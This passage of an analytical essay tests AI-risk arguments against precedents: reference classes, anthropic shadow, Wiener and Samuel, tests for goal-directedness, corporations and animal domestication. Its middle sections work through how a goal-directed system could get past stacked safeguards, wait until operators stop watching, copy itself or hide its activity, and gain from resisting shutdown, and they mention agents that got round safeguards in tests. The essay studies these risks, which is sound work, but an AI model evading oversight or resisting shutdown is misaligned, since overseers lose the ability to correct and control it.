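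Supporters of the outside view can still point to a good record in ordinary planning. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman joined a team designing a school curriculum, which expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Then one member, an expert on such projects, recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. In a 1993 essay, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo wrote that when people apply the inside and outside views equally well, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

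Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that AI could end humanity, accepts that past cases can predict a new one that closely resembles them, but he doubts that this extends to AI. *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (Yudkowsky, 2010) describes Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they usually did. Asking them when they had finished last time would have given a better forecast than asking about their plans. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. The new essay resembles the past essays as closely as they resemble each other, which is roughly what exchangeability requires.

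He argues that nobody has a barrel like that for self-improving AI. Each side can instead choose a reference class that supports the answer it already had, which he calls "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their chosen precedent. One participant in the debate put AI among predictions of a new world, which had supposedly always failed. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, after each of which growth sped up, and projected a new economy that would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could have compared it with the origin of life.

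Yudkowsky objects mainly to people who name a reference class and then treat further argument as a sign of bias. In his view, if taking the "outside view" means that nobody may discuss how AI works, the conversation ends when people have learned almost nothing. Hanson replied that he had discussed Yudkowsky's arguments at length and had never tried to stop anyone from arguing. He also thought that the inside and outside views differ only in degree, since forecasters always use some general concepts, and these can be more or less well tested.

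Hanson (2005) had rejected the need for nearly identical cases several years earlier. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, he suggested looking at past predictions of events that were supposedly unlike anything before them. This is clever because it puts the claim that AI is unprecedented in a reference class of similar claims. But it measures how often such claims are right, not how often unprecedented technologies go wrong.

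Freitas-Groff agrees with Yudkowsky that a reference class shouldn't end a discussion, but sees comparing rival classes as a useful way to start one, because some are more plausible than others and the spread of their answers gives a rough range. The comparison also shows what a person has to believe to reach a high or low estimate. For example, someone who relies on the fate of other species should be more worried about AI.

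This seems the right way to use a default prior. But Freitas-Groff's overall range for the probability of extinction by 2070 runs from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. That range is so wide that good evidence about AI systems themselves should quickly outweigh the prior.

### Can survivors trust their own record?

Anyone who looks back over human history will find that humanity has not died out, because extinction would have left nobody to look. This is a selection effect, and some philosophers have argued that it makes the past look safer than it was.

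*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) calculates how much survivors would underestimate the risk of natural disasters, such as huge volcanic eruptions, if they judged by their own past. Suppose an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in some period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption. People survive on 50 of those and on all 500 planets without one. Of the 550 planets with survivors, only 50, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The real chance was 50%, which is 5.5 times as high.

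Suppose a disaster has probability *P* and the chance of surviving it is *Q*. The real risk, *P*, is then (1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q* times the share of survivors with the disaster in their past. This factor grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can't use history to make a confident estimate of the risk of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees addressed the safety of particle accelerators. They pointed out that cosmic rays with more energy than any accelerator could produce in the near future had been striking the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without destroying them. Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to this evidence, objecting that nobody could have observed any other outcome. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom tried to avoid the problem by using the Earth's age. If such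 cosmic disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late, and from this Tegmark and Bostrom calculated a risk below one in a billion per year.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow is an illusion. Survivors tend to see fewer disasters than the real risk would lead them to expect, but their survival is also evidence that the risk was low. For survivors who don't know the risk, he says, these two considerations cancel out.

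We can check this by counting planets again. Suppose there are 1,000 rough planets, each with a 50% chance of an eruption, and 1,000 calm ones, each with a 10% chance. Eruptions hit 500 rough planets and 100 calm ones, a ratio of five to one. If nine in ten eruptions are fatal, people survive on 50 of the rough planets that had eruptions and 10 of the calm ones, which is still five to one. So a geologist who finds old volcanic ash should judge which kind of planet she is on as she would if eruptions never killed anyone. The same is true if she finds no ash, because people survive on all the planets that had no eruption.

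Thomas makes the same point with two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, so no selection effect could mislead her about its history. If Earth has gone a very long time without a fatal eruption, she should conclude that such eruptions are rare. Jack has the same evidence, so he should conclude the same, even though he would not exist if a fatal eruption had happened.

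In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford (2022) describes a player of Russian roulette who picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. If he pulls the trigger and survives, he should be almost sure that he has the safer gun. If he must play a second round, a player who planned from the outset to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds. One who planned to switch has only about 1 chance in 1,000, because he is certain to face the dangerous gun once. Someone who thinks that surviving the first round is no evidence about the gun would have no reason to prefer keeping it.

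Philosophers disagree about how people should reason about facts such as "I am Jack", and Thomas's argument depends partly on this question. Crisford found that the shadow does appear if there are many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of history, but considers that choice arbitrary. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years.

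The critics have the better argument. A record without extinction is evidence of safety, and we can use the formulas as if we had watched the Earth from Mars. But this doesn't give us any more cases, and ten safe outcomes are weak evidence for Jill too.

A more ordinary kind of survivorship bias can still distort the record. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and notices that none has had a fatal heart attack. He learns nothing about the diet from this, because he chose people who were still alive. If he had chosen them at random when they were young, their survival would have been good evidence. A list of technologies in use today may be biased in the same way, because it leaves out those that people gave up as too dangerous, such as hydrogen-filled passenger airships.

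### What near misses add

Even if Ćirković and colleagues are right about the selection effect, it distorts the record of near misses much less than the record of catastrophes, because people almost always survive near misses to record them. Suppose a kind of incident has a 50% chance of happening in some period and a 1% chance of killing everyone when it does. Their formula then gives a factor of 1.005, so the survivors' record would understate the frequency of these incidents by about 0.5%.

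Near misses also show how little a clean record may prove. Suppose a country has had ten near misses, each with a 1 in 10 chance of becoming a disaster. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. If each had only a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of getting through all ten would be 90%. A clean record is therefore only 2.6 times as likely at the lower risk, which makes it modest evidence that the risk was 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10.

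To do better, investigators have to examine each incident and estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail, as Parker Jones did when he reviewed the Goldsboro bombs. Their estimates will be uncertain, especially when the last safeguard was one officer's judgement. The count of incidents is uncertain too, since governments and companies can keep near misses secret much more easily than disasters.

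## What changes when a system pursues goals?

Forecasts based on past technologies assume the next one will be similar enough. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener questioned this assumption in the journal *Science*, because he thought machines were starting to do something earlier machines could not. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in the same journal that September. Much of their disagreement is still unresolved.

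### Wiener and Samuel

The writer Samuel Butler predicted in the 1860s that machines might come to rule people. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that the machines Butler knew were much less dangerous than newer ones because they supplied only power. The newer machines also did some thinking and communicating, so people could no longer rely on what had seemed obvious about machines a generation earlier. Wiener particularly objected to the saying that only what someone has put into a machine can come out of it, which people took to mean that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

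His main evidence was the kind of checkers (draughts) program that Samuel had written. It reviewed records of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces and mobility. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but could not foresee the weights or tactics it would arrive at.

Losing at checkers harms nobody, so Wiener needed a further argument that such machines could be dangerous, and part of it concerned the purposes people give them. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may go bankrupt because the factory will keep making bottles nobody wants to buy. A military machine trained on war games might win on points and destroy the country it was defending if the rules for victory didn't match what the country wanted.

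The rest of Wiener's argument concerned speed. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he can't feel where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch may learn too late that he should have used it, which is roughly what happened at Knight Capital. Wiener therefore wrote that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

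Samuel answered that a machine is not a genie and has no will. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that its apparent intentions were either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that followed from them by rules the programmer had specified. Burck (1964) reports in *Will the computer outwit man?* that Samuel expected programs to modify their own rules one day and even design more powerful computers, but only after people had shown them how. He argued that people would need to understand the process still better to do that, so they would stay in control.

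Samuel's point about will doesn't answer Wiener, because the machines in Wiener's examples don't need a will. The bottle factory's purpose comes entirely from its owner, and that purpose bankrupts him. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", because people did not realise what they could and could not leave to machines.

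Samuel's point about understanding is better, and it held for programs whose rules people wrote out. But he made an exception for a machine as complex as the brain, which could act independently of people. He thought people were about as likely to build one as every American was to have a heart attack on the same night. Today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, loosely inspired by the brain. An automatic training procedure sets the strengths of their connections, and developers understand that procedure much better than the networks it produces. Samuel's exception therefore describes these systems better than his general point does.

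Samuel later claimed to have been right. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, commenting on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and credited computers with contributing greatly to progress. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* uses Wiener's record in the same way against people who worry about AI now. Both make a small version of the argument from past technologies. The record is fair evidence against Wiener's prediction of mass unemployment, which had not come true. But he expected machines to dominate people only if they came to operate at a higher and higher level. In 1981 few computers outside laboratories chose their own way of reaching a goal, so two decades without that disaster were very weak evidence that he was wrong about it.

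### How to test for a goal

It is easier to test whether a system is goal-directed than whether it has a will, which nobody knows how to test. A goal-directed system selects actions for their expected results and changes them when obstacles appear.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested treating something as having goals when this helps us to predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its millions of calculations, but she can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it is trying to win. We can predict the fall of a stone without assuming that it is trying to reach the ground. But this test depends partly on how much the observer knows, since an engineer may be able to predict the program without assuming it has a goal. The test can also mislead us when something produces a useful result by accident,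 like a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and suggest testing for this by experiment. The rock is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe.

"Discovering Agents" gives a mouse on ice as its simplest example of an agent. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but one time in four it slips and ends up on the other side. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and otherwise on the left. A mouse that goes right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and one that goes left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, the odds reverse. A mouse with enough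 trials to learn this will start going left.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. If they change the setup so that its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop responding to changes in the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

Here is how six systems do on the two tests. Of these, Kenton and colleagues discuss only the thermostat.

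| System | Does assuming a goal help people predict it? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | No, physics works better | No |
| Thermostat | A little | No |
| Ordinary autopilot | Yes, in normal flight | No |
| Slammer worm | A little | No |
| Chess program | Yes, a great deal | Yes, if someone gives it the new rules |
| AI agent | Yes | Often, if it gets the information |

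If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the old thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold and make the room colder. An autopilot corrects for gusts of wind, but it also follows a fixed rule, as the faulty software on the Boeing 737 MAX did. If a mechanic connected the controls backwards, the autopilot would push the aircraft further off course.

A chess program that searches ahead works out the results of its moves from stored rules. If a programmer edits those rules so that pawns can move backwards, the same search will find different moves. The program is goal-directed in this sense, but its model of the world covers only the chessboard. It can't plan to protect its power supply, because its model doesn't include one. Whether a goal-directed system is easy to turn off therefore depends partly on how much of the world it can take into account.

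An AI agent is typically a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task. Kenton and colleagues say that a system generally fails their test for agency once its training has finished, because it won't adapt unless somebody retrains it. But they count humans as agents partly because we can tell a person that her actions will have different effects. We can tell many AI agents the same thing. If an agent clearing disk space reads that the delete command now only moves files to an archive, it may well choose another command. By this reasoning, such agents pass the test without retraining.

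Whether a system counts as an agent can also depend on whether we include whatever created it. A designer who knew that the heater now cooled the room would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Conficker's makers wrote new versions when defenders blocked the old ones, so the worm and its makers together were an agent, though the worm on its own was not. Training an AI system can work in the same way. Even if the finished system never plans anything, training selects for whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that gets round a rule.

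### What happens to safeguards

A burglar who finds the front door locked changes his approach. He may try the windows, come back when the owners are out, or befriend someone who has a key. A river in flood may happen to reach the weak part of a flood wall, but it doesn't look for it.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a case like this, in which a person can override an AI system's decisions. They find that a system trying to get the best result should generally account for the chance of being overridden. For example, suppose a delivery robot scores 10 points for crossing a lawn and 6 for going round by the path. If a gardener stops it on the lawn half the time, and it then scores nothing, the lawn is worth 5 on average and the robot does better on the path. The safeguard works by deterring the robot, which a flood wall cannot do to a river. But if the gardener leaves for lunch and the chance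 of being stopped falls to one in ten, the lawn is worth 9 on average, so a robot that knows this will cross then.

Not all systems respond like this. Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, whose model Kenton and colleagues used, had found that some learning algorithms ignore such interventions while others try to avoid them to varying degrees. How developers train a system can therefore affect whether it treats a safeguard as an obstacle.

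This matters for any safety calculation that multiplies probabilities. The chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails *when the first has failed*. If they fail independently, as Sandia's calculation for nuclear bombs assumed, the second number is the second safeguard's usual failure rate. A shared cause can make that calculation wrong, as when birds hit both engines of a plane. A goal-directed system can be a worse shared cause, because it may keep looking until it finds a way past both safeguards.

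A lock with two dials shows how large the effect can be. If each dial has 1,000 positions, a thief may have to try a million combinations. But if the first dial clicks when it is in the right position, he needs at most 2,000 tries, because he can solve each dial separately.

Catching failed attempts early makes a system much less likely to get past its safeguards. Suppose each attempt on a safeguard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each failed attempt carries a 1 in 100 chance that the operators notice and shut the system down for good. The system then has about a 9% chance of getting past one safeguard before it is caught, and about a 0.8% chance of getting past two. The second figure is roughly 8,000 times the one-in-a-million chance of getting past both with a single attempt at each. If the operators notice one failed attempt in ten, the chance of getting past both falls to about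 1 in 10,000. These figures assume that the system tries at random. A system that can plan may need fewer attempts, and one that can tell when people are watching may wait until they stop.

A safeguard can seem sound because the analyst has missed one of these connections. Researchers have suggested that a system that recommends articles or videos might push users towards extreme views, because people with extreme views are easier to predict. One proposed remedy was to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user rather than for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past clicks. The way people's opinions respond to recommendations therefore affects the click data, the model built from them, and what the system learns to recommend. The system may still learn to influence opinions, even though the original diagram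 showed no incentive to do so.

Scientists often assume that if one part of a process changes, the other parts will go on working as before. For example, air gets colder with altitude in the same way in flat and mountainous country, so measurements made in one are useful in the other. This assumption can fail when part of the process is an agent's decisions, because changing another part may change those decisions too. A safeguard's record under one set of conditions, or from before the agent knew about it, may then be a poor guide to how well it will work later.

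Security engineers have long dealt with opponents who look for weaknesses. This partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since their rule of "least privilege" doesn't rely on failures being random. A system with no access to a bank account can't empty it, however many plans it considers, unless it finds a way to get access.

### Why different goals can lead to the same actions

Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are central to a later argument for expecting conflict between people and AI systems. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special care. Nick Bostrom later named this general idea instrumental convergence. Systems with very different final goals may pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on, keeping their final goals unchanged,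 and gaining money, computing power or knowledge, because these would help with nearly any task.

We can describe a system's reason for avoiding shutdown without knowing its goal. Let *p* be the chance that the system achieves its goal if it keeps running, *q* the chance that the goal comes about anyway if somebody turns the system off, and *s* the chance that somebody would turn it off. Preventing the shutdown raises the system's chance of success by *s*(*p* − *q*), which is positive if *p* is larger than *q*, whether the goal is to cure a disease or to count paper clips.

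But preventing a shutdown also takes effort and carries risks, so a small increase in the chance of success may not justify it. Suppose an agent booking a train ticket has a 95% chance of success if it stays on, no chance if it is turned off, and a 0.1% chance of being turned off before it finishes. Preventing the shutdown would raise its chance of success by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so almost any effort or risk would outweigh the gain. Now suppose a ten-year project has an 80% chance of success with the agent running it and a 10% chance without it, and the agent has a 40% chance of being turned off. Preventing the shutdown would then raise the chance of success by 28 percentage points. If part of a system's goal is to stop when its operators tell it to, resisting them would be a failure. Alignment researchers would like to build such systems, but nobody has shown how to do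 it reliably for very capable ones.

A system could be dangerous without hating people. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, traces the danger to indifference and compares it to the treatment of the sea mink, which hunters wiped out without intending to. Eden also notes that Omohundro's argument covers a restricted class of systems, such as those that improve themselves and act to maximise a measure of success. Eden nevertheless concludes that AI's risk is essentially like that of any powerful technology, and takes this as a reason for precautions such as those governments adopted for nuclear material.

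### How strong will the goals be?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), objects that goal-directedness comes in degrees. A thermostat is at one extreme. Grace then imagines a thermostat that also controls the windows and, much further along, one that buys research and builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The other extreme would be a system that always takes whichever action best serves its goal, but she points out that no physical system can be quite like that because the necessary calculations are intractable.

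Many useful systems might stay near the thermostat's end of the spectrum. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to do it or trying to improve itself. Customers might also prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

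Some theorists expect weakly goal-directed systems to become more strongly goal-directed over time, because inconsistent preferences leave a system worse off and so give it a reason to correct them. Grace doubts that this would always work. For example, a system might rank apples above bananas, bananas level with oranges, oranges above pears, and pears above apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it moves oranges down to the level of pears. Its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are rarer than successful ones, but says she doesn't know.

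She also objects that few goals make it worthwhile to seize a lot of power. She would like some good romance, for instance, but getting it through world domination would take a ridiculous amount of effort. A player who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time gathering resources for future games. This fits the calculation for the agent booking a train ticket.

These are good objections to the claim that any goal-directed system would try to take over the world. They do less to support step 4 of the argument from past technologies, which concerns human direction. A system can get out of its operators' control by copying itself to another computer or hiding what it is doing, and neither requires a goal that would justify taking over the world. The Morris worm had no goals, and it still spread out of its creator's control. AI developers also have a commercial reason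 to make systems more goal-directed, as Grace acknowledges, because customers can then hand over an objective without working out every step. In one of the futures she sketched in 2022, demand was mostly for systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generators of the time. Since then, AI companies have worked hard on agents that carry out long tasks, and some agents have got round safeguards in tests.

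### Does intelligence bring power?

Goals matter less if a system lacks the power to act on them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that people's power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. Grace makes a similar point by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of his advantage comes from knowledge other people have built up and from institutions such as banks.

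Large research projects also depend on the work of many people. The Manhattan Project employed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. We shouldn't expect an AI system somewhat cleverer than any human to match a whole society. It may also lack what people get from their place in society, such as wages, property, legal rights and other people's trust. Its human rivals will have AI tools too, so a system that far outperforms an unaided person may not far outperform a person using the latest software.

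This makes a sudden takeover by one slightly superhuman system less plausible. But Grace herself guesses that AI systems will easily beat people at extracting knowledge from humanity's records and at coordinating with each other. If so, it is not very reassuring that power depends on shared knowledge and cooperation. AI systems can also use tools. If power comes from tools, a company that gives an agent a bank account and control of the company's computers is giving it power. Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to limit that access, so much depends on whether companies will do so when a rival gains business by allowing more.

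In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from the claim that AI's effects will arrive gradually to the claim that AI is a normal technology. A system could take decades to spread through the economy and still respond to safeguards in a way that electricity never did.

### Are corporations a precedent?

People already live with goal-directed systems that can do far more than any individual. Grace takes the usual argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces "AI" with "corporations". Corporations pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare, and they gain money and influence because these help them make more profit. By the same reasoning, corporations should have destroyed us, but people and governments have mostly kept the problems they cause manageable. Grace concludes that anyone who expects worse from AI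 has to explain what makes it different.

Corporations treat safeguards as obstacles. Volkswagen fitted about 11 million diesel cars with software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road. The official test was useless for these cars because the company knew how it worked. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable instruments while driving on ordinary roads. The company paid more than 30 billion euros in fines, compensation and other costs, and courts sent some of its managers to prison. People regained control, but only after several years.

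The East India Company began as a trading business, but by the early nineteenth century it had a private army of about 200,000 men. It ruled much of India until the British government replaced it in 1858. The change somewhat helped officials in London who wanted to control the company, but Indians still had no control over their rulers.

Grace anticipates replies that corporations are made of humans, are not clever enough, or don't pursue their goals coherently enough to be so dangerous. The first reply is the most convincing, because nearly every way of controlling a corporation depends on the people in it. Managers fear prison, employees leak documents, and a plan to harm the public needs many people to carry it out, some of whom are part of that public. Meetings and contracts also slow corporations down, which gives regulators a chance to keep up. An AI agent doesn't fear prison and may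 work much faster than the people supervising it.

Still, AI agents are in some ways easier to oversee than corporations. Developers can copy an agent, run it thousands of times in invented situations and examine its internal workings, none of which anyone can do with Volkswagen. They can also delete it without putting anybody out of work. Corporations show that people can live with powerful goal-directed systems, but they are a poor guide to whether people can control one that has no humans inside it. Animals are a closer comparison for that question.

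## How did people gain control over domesticated animals?

When a ewe breaks away from the flock, a good sheepdog runs round to head her off and changes course if she turns. The dog is pursuing a goal, yet it lies down when the shepherd whistles. Domestic animals are people's main success in controlling beings that act on their own, so they are probably the best precedent for the view that people will keep control of goal-directed AI.

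### Taming and domestication

Taming changes one animal during its lifetime. A hand-reared wolf may tolerate the person who raised it, but its cubs will be as wary of people as any others. Domestication changes a whole population, so that the young are easier to handle from birth, though a domestic horse still needs breaking in. The genetics paper *Selection for tameness modulates the expression of heme related genes* describes domestication as genetic change over generations, combined with what each animal experiences in its own life.

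Biologists disagree about which animals count as domesticated. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich use the most common test, which is whether people control the animals' reproduction. House cats only partly pass, because most choose their own mates. In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) instead count any population that lives off an environment people have altered. That would include city rats, which nobody directs. Spengler and Oliveira (2026) largely accept a similar criticism of a definition Spengler helped write, which is that it erases the difference between domesticated animals and those that merely live alongside people. The test of who decides which animals breed is more useful for judging human control.

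### How herders did it

The first domestication may not have been deliberate. Dogs descend from wolves that began living around people at least 15,000 years ago, perhaps because the less fearful ones could feed near camps. People controlled herd animals more directly. At Ganj Dareh in western Iran, archaeologists found that herders about 10,000 years ago killed most male goats young and kept the females for years. This makes sense for breeding, since a few males can father all the kids.

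Herders also controlled what the animals ate and where they went. Animals that depend on people for winter fodder have a reason to come back, and fences, tethers and dogs keep many of the others from straying. Farmers slaughtered bulls that gored people, which also prevented them from fathering more calves. Castration let farmers keep a strong male for work without breeding from him.

Domestication did not give animals new desires. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, it mostly changes how easily something triggers a behaviour and leaves the basic motivation alone. Domestic pigs still want to build nests. When researchers bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, to be less afraid of people, the birds became calmer but were just as keen to perch and bathe in dust. Farmers can live with these desires because they cost little to satisfy.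 The animals' interests do conflict with the farmer's when he sends them to slaughter, but the animals don't know where they are being taken.

### The fox experiment

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone at an institute in Novosibirsk, Siberia. His colleague Trut (1999) describes the first 40 years in *Early Canid Domestication*. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. The staff did not train the foxes, kept them in cages for most of their lives and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change would come from breeding.

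From the age of one month, each pup was tested monthly by an experimenter who offered it food by hand and tried to stroke it. When the pup was seven or eight months old, the staff put it in one of three classes. Foxes in the lowest class ran away or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. The staff let only the tamest breed, which in later years usually meant no more than 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. For a long time, the institute covered most of its expenses by selling the pelts of foxes it culled.

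In the sixth generation, some foxes began to whimper for attention and lick people's hands like dogs, so the staff added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". These were then 2% of the foxes, according to *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, a later account by Trut in Scientific American. They made up 18% of pups by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. After 30 to 35 generations and about 45,000 foxes, they were 70 to 80% of the herd.

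The team also swapped newborn pups between mothers with different temperaments, and transplanted embryos, to separate inheritance from upbringing. About 35% of the variation in how foxes defended themselves against the experimenter was genetic. Ordinary farm pups first show fear of unfamiliar things at six weeks, but the tame pups did so at nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. By the twelfth generation, the level of stress hormones in the tame foxes' blood was little more than half that of unselected foxes, and it later halved again.

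But the researchers could not breed every trait they wanted. Fur farmers had for decades wanted foxes that reproduced all year, and the researchers hoped to breed them. A few vixens did mate twice in a year, but none of the pups from matings outside the normal season survived to adulthood. Selection works only if the animals vary in useful ways, and foxes vary very little in when they breed.

The foxes Belyaev started with were already tamer than wild foxes, as Trut wrote in 1999, although popular accounts often say he turned wild foxes into pets within ten generations. Lord and colleagues traced these founders to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had been breeding foxes since the 1880s. Most wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and the females often ate their young, so the farmers' later foxes descended from the few that coped. A 1922 photograph shows Leo Frank, a fur promoter,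 holding a fox in his arms. In 1928 he supplied 65 pairs to start the Soviet fur industry. Lord and colleagues conclude that Belyaev was selecting for a tendency the foxes already had, which would explain why they changed so fast.

They also question Belyaev's view that breeding for tameness alone had produced other features of domestic animals, such as white patches. These patches appeared in 12% of the selected foxes and 1% of the others, but the Canadian farmers had already bred for white markings, and nobody had shown that the tamer foxes within the herd were more likely to have them. In a herd descended from so few animals, the difference could be due to chance.

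After about 50 years of captive breeding, most of the founding foxes still reacted to a human hand with fear or aggression, according to *Human Social Evolution*. A 2024 study described by the University of Illinois found that the Novosibirsk foxes have much the same genetic origins as other farmed foxes. Those other foxes did not become tame, so Belyaev's selection must have made much of the difference. His experiment is good evidence that breeders can quickly change behaviour in a population already adapted to captivity, but it doesn't show how long it takes to domesticate wild animals. When Trut's group tried to domesticate river otters caught in the wild, only eight out of 50 contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up.

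### Animals that people never domesticated

Domestic animals are a biased sample because they include only the species people succeeded in domesticating. The geographer Jared Diamond tried to count the others in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). His candidates were all wild land mammals that are herbivores or omnivores and weigh over 100 pounds (45 kg) on average, which excludes the ancestors of dogs and cats. People had domesticated 14 of these 148 species, or 9%. Thirteen came from the 72 candidates in Europe and Asia, and only one, the ancestor of the llama and alpaca, came from the 76 elsewhere.

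Diamond explained domestication by the animals' characteristics. Live Science's *Why Can't All Animals Be Domesticated?* lists his six criteria, and an animal that fails even one is a poor candidate. It must live on cheap food, grow quickly, breed in captivity, have a fairly mild temper, not panic when enclosed, and have a social hierarchy that a person can take over. Zebras fail because they bite and get more dangerous with age, and gazelles because they may batter themselves to death against a fence. Lienhard, an engineer who summarised Diamond's argument for radio, adds that cats won't accept a human leader.

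Critics object that such reasons are easy to find afterwards. The economics blog Econlib (2005) presents an imaginary history in which Incas land in Europe in 1492 with deadly llama cavalry, and Inca historians later declare the horse hopeless. Diamond argued that Africans and Native Americans readily adopted imported livestock, so they would have domesticated local species if they could. The anthropologist Gregory Cochran, quoted by Isegoria, replies that this is like equating using a mobile phone with inventing one. Some societies may have chosen not to domesticate the animals they had. Shortform's *The History of Domesticated Farm Animals in Eurasia* mentions scholars who think the Aztecs had five suitable species that they never domesticated. New Zealanders have farmed red deer since about 1970, although deer are a standard example of an animal too nervous to keep.

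Diamond's best evidence is that modern breeders had little success in organised attempts to domesticate eland, elk, moose, musk oxen, zebras and bison. But they had only decades, whereas early herders had thousands of years. We don't know whether anybody seriously tried to domesticate most of the 134 other species, so the 9% that were domesticated can't be treated as a success rate. Even a true success rate would be a poor guide to danger, because people who gave up on zebras could leave them alone and ride horses instead.

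### Elephants, dogs and feral pigs

People in Asia have used elephants for war and work for thousands of years, but they have never really domesticated them by breeding them for docility over many generations. An elephant is pregnant for about 22 months, and her calf needs well over a decade to become strong enough for heavy work, so it was usually cheaper to catch a young wild elephant and tame it. Many of the elephants in Myanmar's timber camps were born there, but their keepers let them loose in the forest at night, where they choose their own mates, often wild bulls.

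A handler therefore has to rely on training and on the elephant's habit of obeying. Both can fail, especially during musth, a period when a bull's testosterone rises sharply and he may attack anyone. Captive elephants kill handlers in India every year. In 1994 a circus elephant named Tyke killed her trainer during a show in Honolulu and ran into the streets, where police fired more than 80 shots before she died.

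Dogs are much safer, though not harmless. They killed 468 people in the United States from 2011 to 2021, according to death certificates. Annual deaths rose from 35 in 2018 to 81 in 2021, or about one per million dogs. Dogs kill far more people by spreading rabies. The World Health Organization estimates that rabies kills about 59,000 people a year, nearly all of whom caught it from a dog. Most of these deaths are in Asia and Africa, where many dogs roam freely and are unvaccinated. People can also use dogs to do harm. Boudry and Friederich point out that people bred some dogs to fight, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe".

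Domestication can also partly reverse. Animals go feral when they escape and start choosing their own mates and finding their own food. Dingoes descend from domestic dogs that people took to Australia more than 3,000 years ago. The western United States had about 73,000 free-roaming horses and donkeys in 2025, nearly three times as many as the government wants there. The country also has over 6 million feral pigs, which ruin crops despite heavy hunting and trapping. Several tame foxes escaped from the farm at Novosibirsk for days, but all of them came back, and Trut thinks they would probably have died otherwise.

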